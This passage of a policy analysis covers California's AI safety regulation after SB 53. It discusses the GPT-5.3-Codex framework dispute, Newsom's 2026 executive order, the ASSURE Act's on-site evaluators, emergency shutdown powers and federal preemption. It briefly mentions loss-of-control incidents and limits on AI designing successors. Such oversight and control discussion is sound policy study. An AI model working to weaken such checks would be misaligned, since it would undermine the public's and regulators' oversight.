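The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of whether a developer must keep its promises under SB 53. The Midas Project argued that the release violated both the law and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported OpenAI's reply that the framework required the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

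Whether OpenAI was right depends on how well the model can work alone for long periods, which better scaffolds tend to improve. A model that can't do this in one agent program may manage it in another. So even if OpenAI was right in February that it didn't need the safeguards, they could have become necessary by the summer without any new training. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to reassess the model only if OpenAI's own framework called for it.

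The same accusation would be harder to bring today, because OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53.

The California attorney general's November lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims may be easier to prove than a case that a company broke its framework, because the claims are public. The lawsuit gives companies less reason to retest their models and more reason to be careful about what they say, though a company that makes specific safety claims has to keep them true.

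### California's plans for more oversight

Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's rules on 18 September 2026. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- requiring large developers to have independent verification organisations on site for regular audits and evaluations
- requiring independent checks of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
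- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents

The order also set deadlines for two auditing laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and the agency must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence, and the agency must complete the preparations by 1 December 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A voluntary audit under SB 813 would be relevant evidence in a later lawsuit against the developer but wouldn't decide the case.

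The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

Checks that continue through deployment would be the biggest change for released models. They could give California something close to the Code's monitoring duty, enforced by an outsider. But the summary doesn't specify whether testers would have to try scaffolds that other people built, and a yearly test in the developer's own software would miss much of what happens after release.

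#### Trust, then verify

A week before the recommendations, Ziosi and colleagues published the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They say SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the results.

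SB 53 clearly places trust in companies, but it provides much less for verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports that companies write about themselves, and it has no equivalent of the Article 92 power to test a model. ARI's description of SB 53 is closer to the text than Carnegie's, although the Carnegie report also concludes that California must strengthen its system of evaluation and shouldn't treat SB 53 as final.

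The report also shows how few people work in this field. It discloses that one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works for OpenAI. A state that wants hundreds of independent evaluators may have trouble finding them.

#### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December, the first day for new bills, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would turn much of this into law. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) reasons that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents came from voluntary disclosure, and that accountability "cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information".

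The bill would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. It would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or reveal information about one. It would also widen and speed up incident reporting. All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The bill would define large developers by their spending on frontier AI research and development (more than $100 million a year) instead of their revenue.

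The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the text of AB 1 and strongly supports it, subject to technical fixes. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. It would therefore impose duties on all three developers in the earlier example, who had none in California because their models each took 6 × 10^25 operations.

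For a model already on the market, the evaluators look more useful than the new assessments. Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions assessment before internal use and before release, but not a new one when somebody else makes the model more capable. Unlike outsiders, an evaluator inside the company could at least see whether its staff had noticed the new scaffold and whether anyone had run the test.

Evaluators on site could also lose their independence, because they would work beside the company's staff every day and might hope for jobs there later. Having the state assign them helps, and rotating them between companies would help too. The bill also needs to protect trade secrets, since evaluators would see the sort of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

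The state Department of Justice is a co-sponsor of AB 1 and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author, Mowshowitz reports. Even with their support, an ordinary bill from the 2027 session would take effect in 2028, because California laws normally take effect the January after they pass. An urgency clause could make it take effect sooner but needs a two-thirds vote. Newsom, whom Xavier Becerra will soon succeed, planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for new AI laws before they pass (Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

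SB 27, a second bill introduced the same day, would go much further by letting the state limit how fast AI capabilities advance. It deals mostly with how companies develop new models rather than what happens to old ones.

### The case against more state rules

The American Enterprise Institute's case for starting with transparency rather than detailed rules is also a reason to hold off on AB 1. When Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the first official summary of incidents hadn't appeared. On this view, California is about to change its approach before seeing how SB 53 has worked.

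Waiting another year may not give lawmakers much more evidence if companies choose what to measure and the state counts almost nothing as an incident. The argument for waiting works better against rules that fix particular tests than against outside checks, because an evaluator can change methods when the technology changes.

Another objection is that changing California's law would make compliance more costly and less clear. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, and the amendment brought it closer to California's law. If California changes its law, the two will differ again. Companies could face one definition of a large developer in California and another in New York, while auditors in Illinois check something else. Frontier developers can afford the lawyers, but the lower threshold in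 AB 1 would cover more companies, some of which may have fewer staff to spare.

Critics of such laws also warn of regulatory capture, in which big companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that bills like AB 1 place meaningful restrictions only on frontier labs, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That seems right for now, but it would be less true if training costs fell and newcomers began to cross a fixed threshold.

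### The federal threat

The Trump administration wants one light national standard instead of separate state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". His later policy framework asked for federal law to preempt, or override, state law, including rules on "AI development". In spring 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

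An executive order can't repeal a state law. Federal lawyers would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or Congress would have to pass a law overriding it. The Justice Department has set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring such court challenges, and Moses wrote in November that California's laws were among its targets.

Congress has been slower. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Illinois Times reported. Newsom gave the same reason for his September order. SB 53 remained in force in December, and developers still had to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January.

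The state laws leave room for a federal system of incident reporting. New York's new office can let developers follow a federal standard instead if it is about as strict or stricter and they send the state copies of their reports. California has a similar rule. Davis Polk found no such federal standard when it reviewed New York's final text.

A broader federal law could change far more, depending on which existing rules it adopted. If it made SB 53 the national standard and barred states from adding to it, developers would still have to follow their own frameworks, but Illinois could lose its audits and California its planned evaluators. The AI Office would then be the only regulator with clear legal power to test a released American model without the developer's consent, and only if the model was on the European market.
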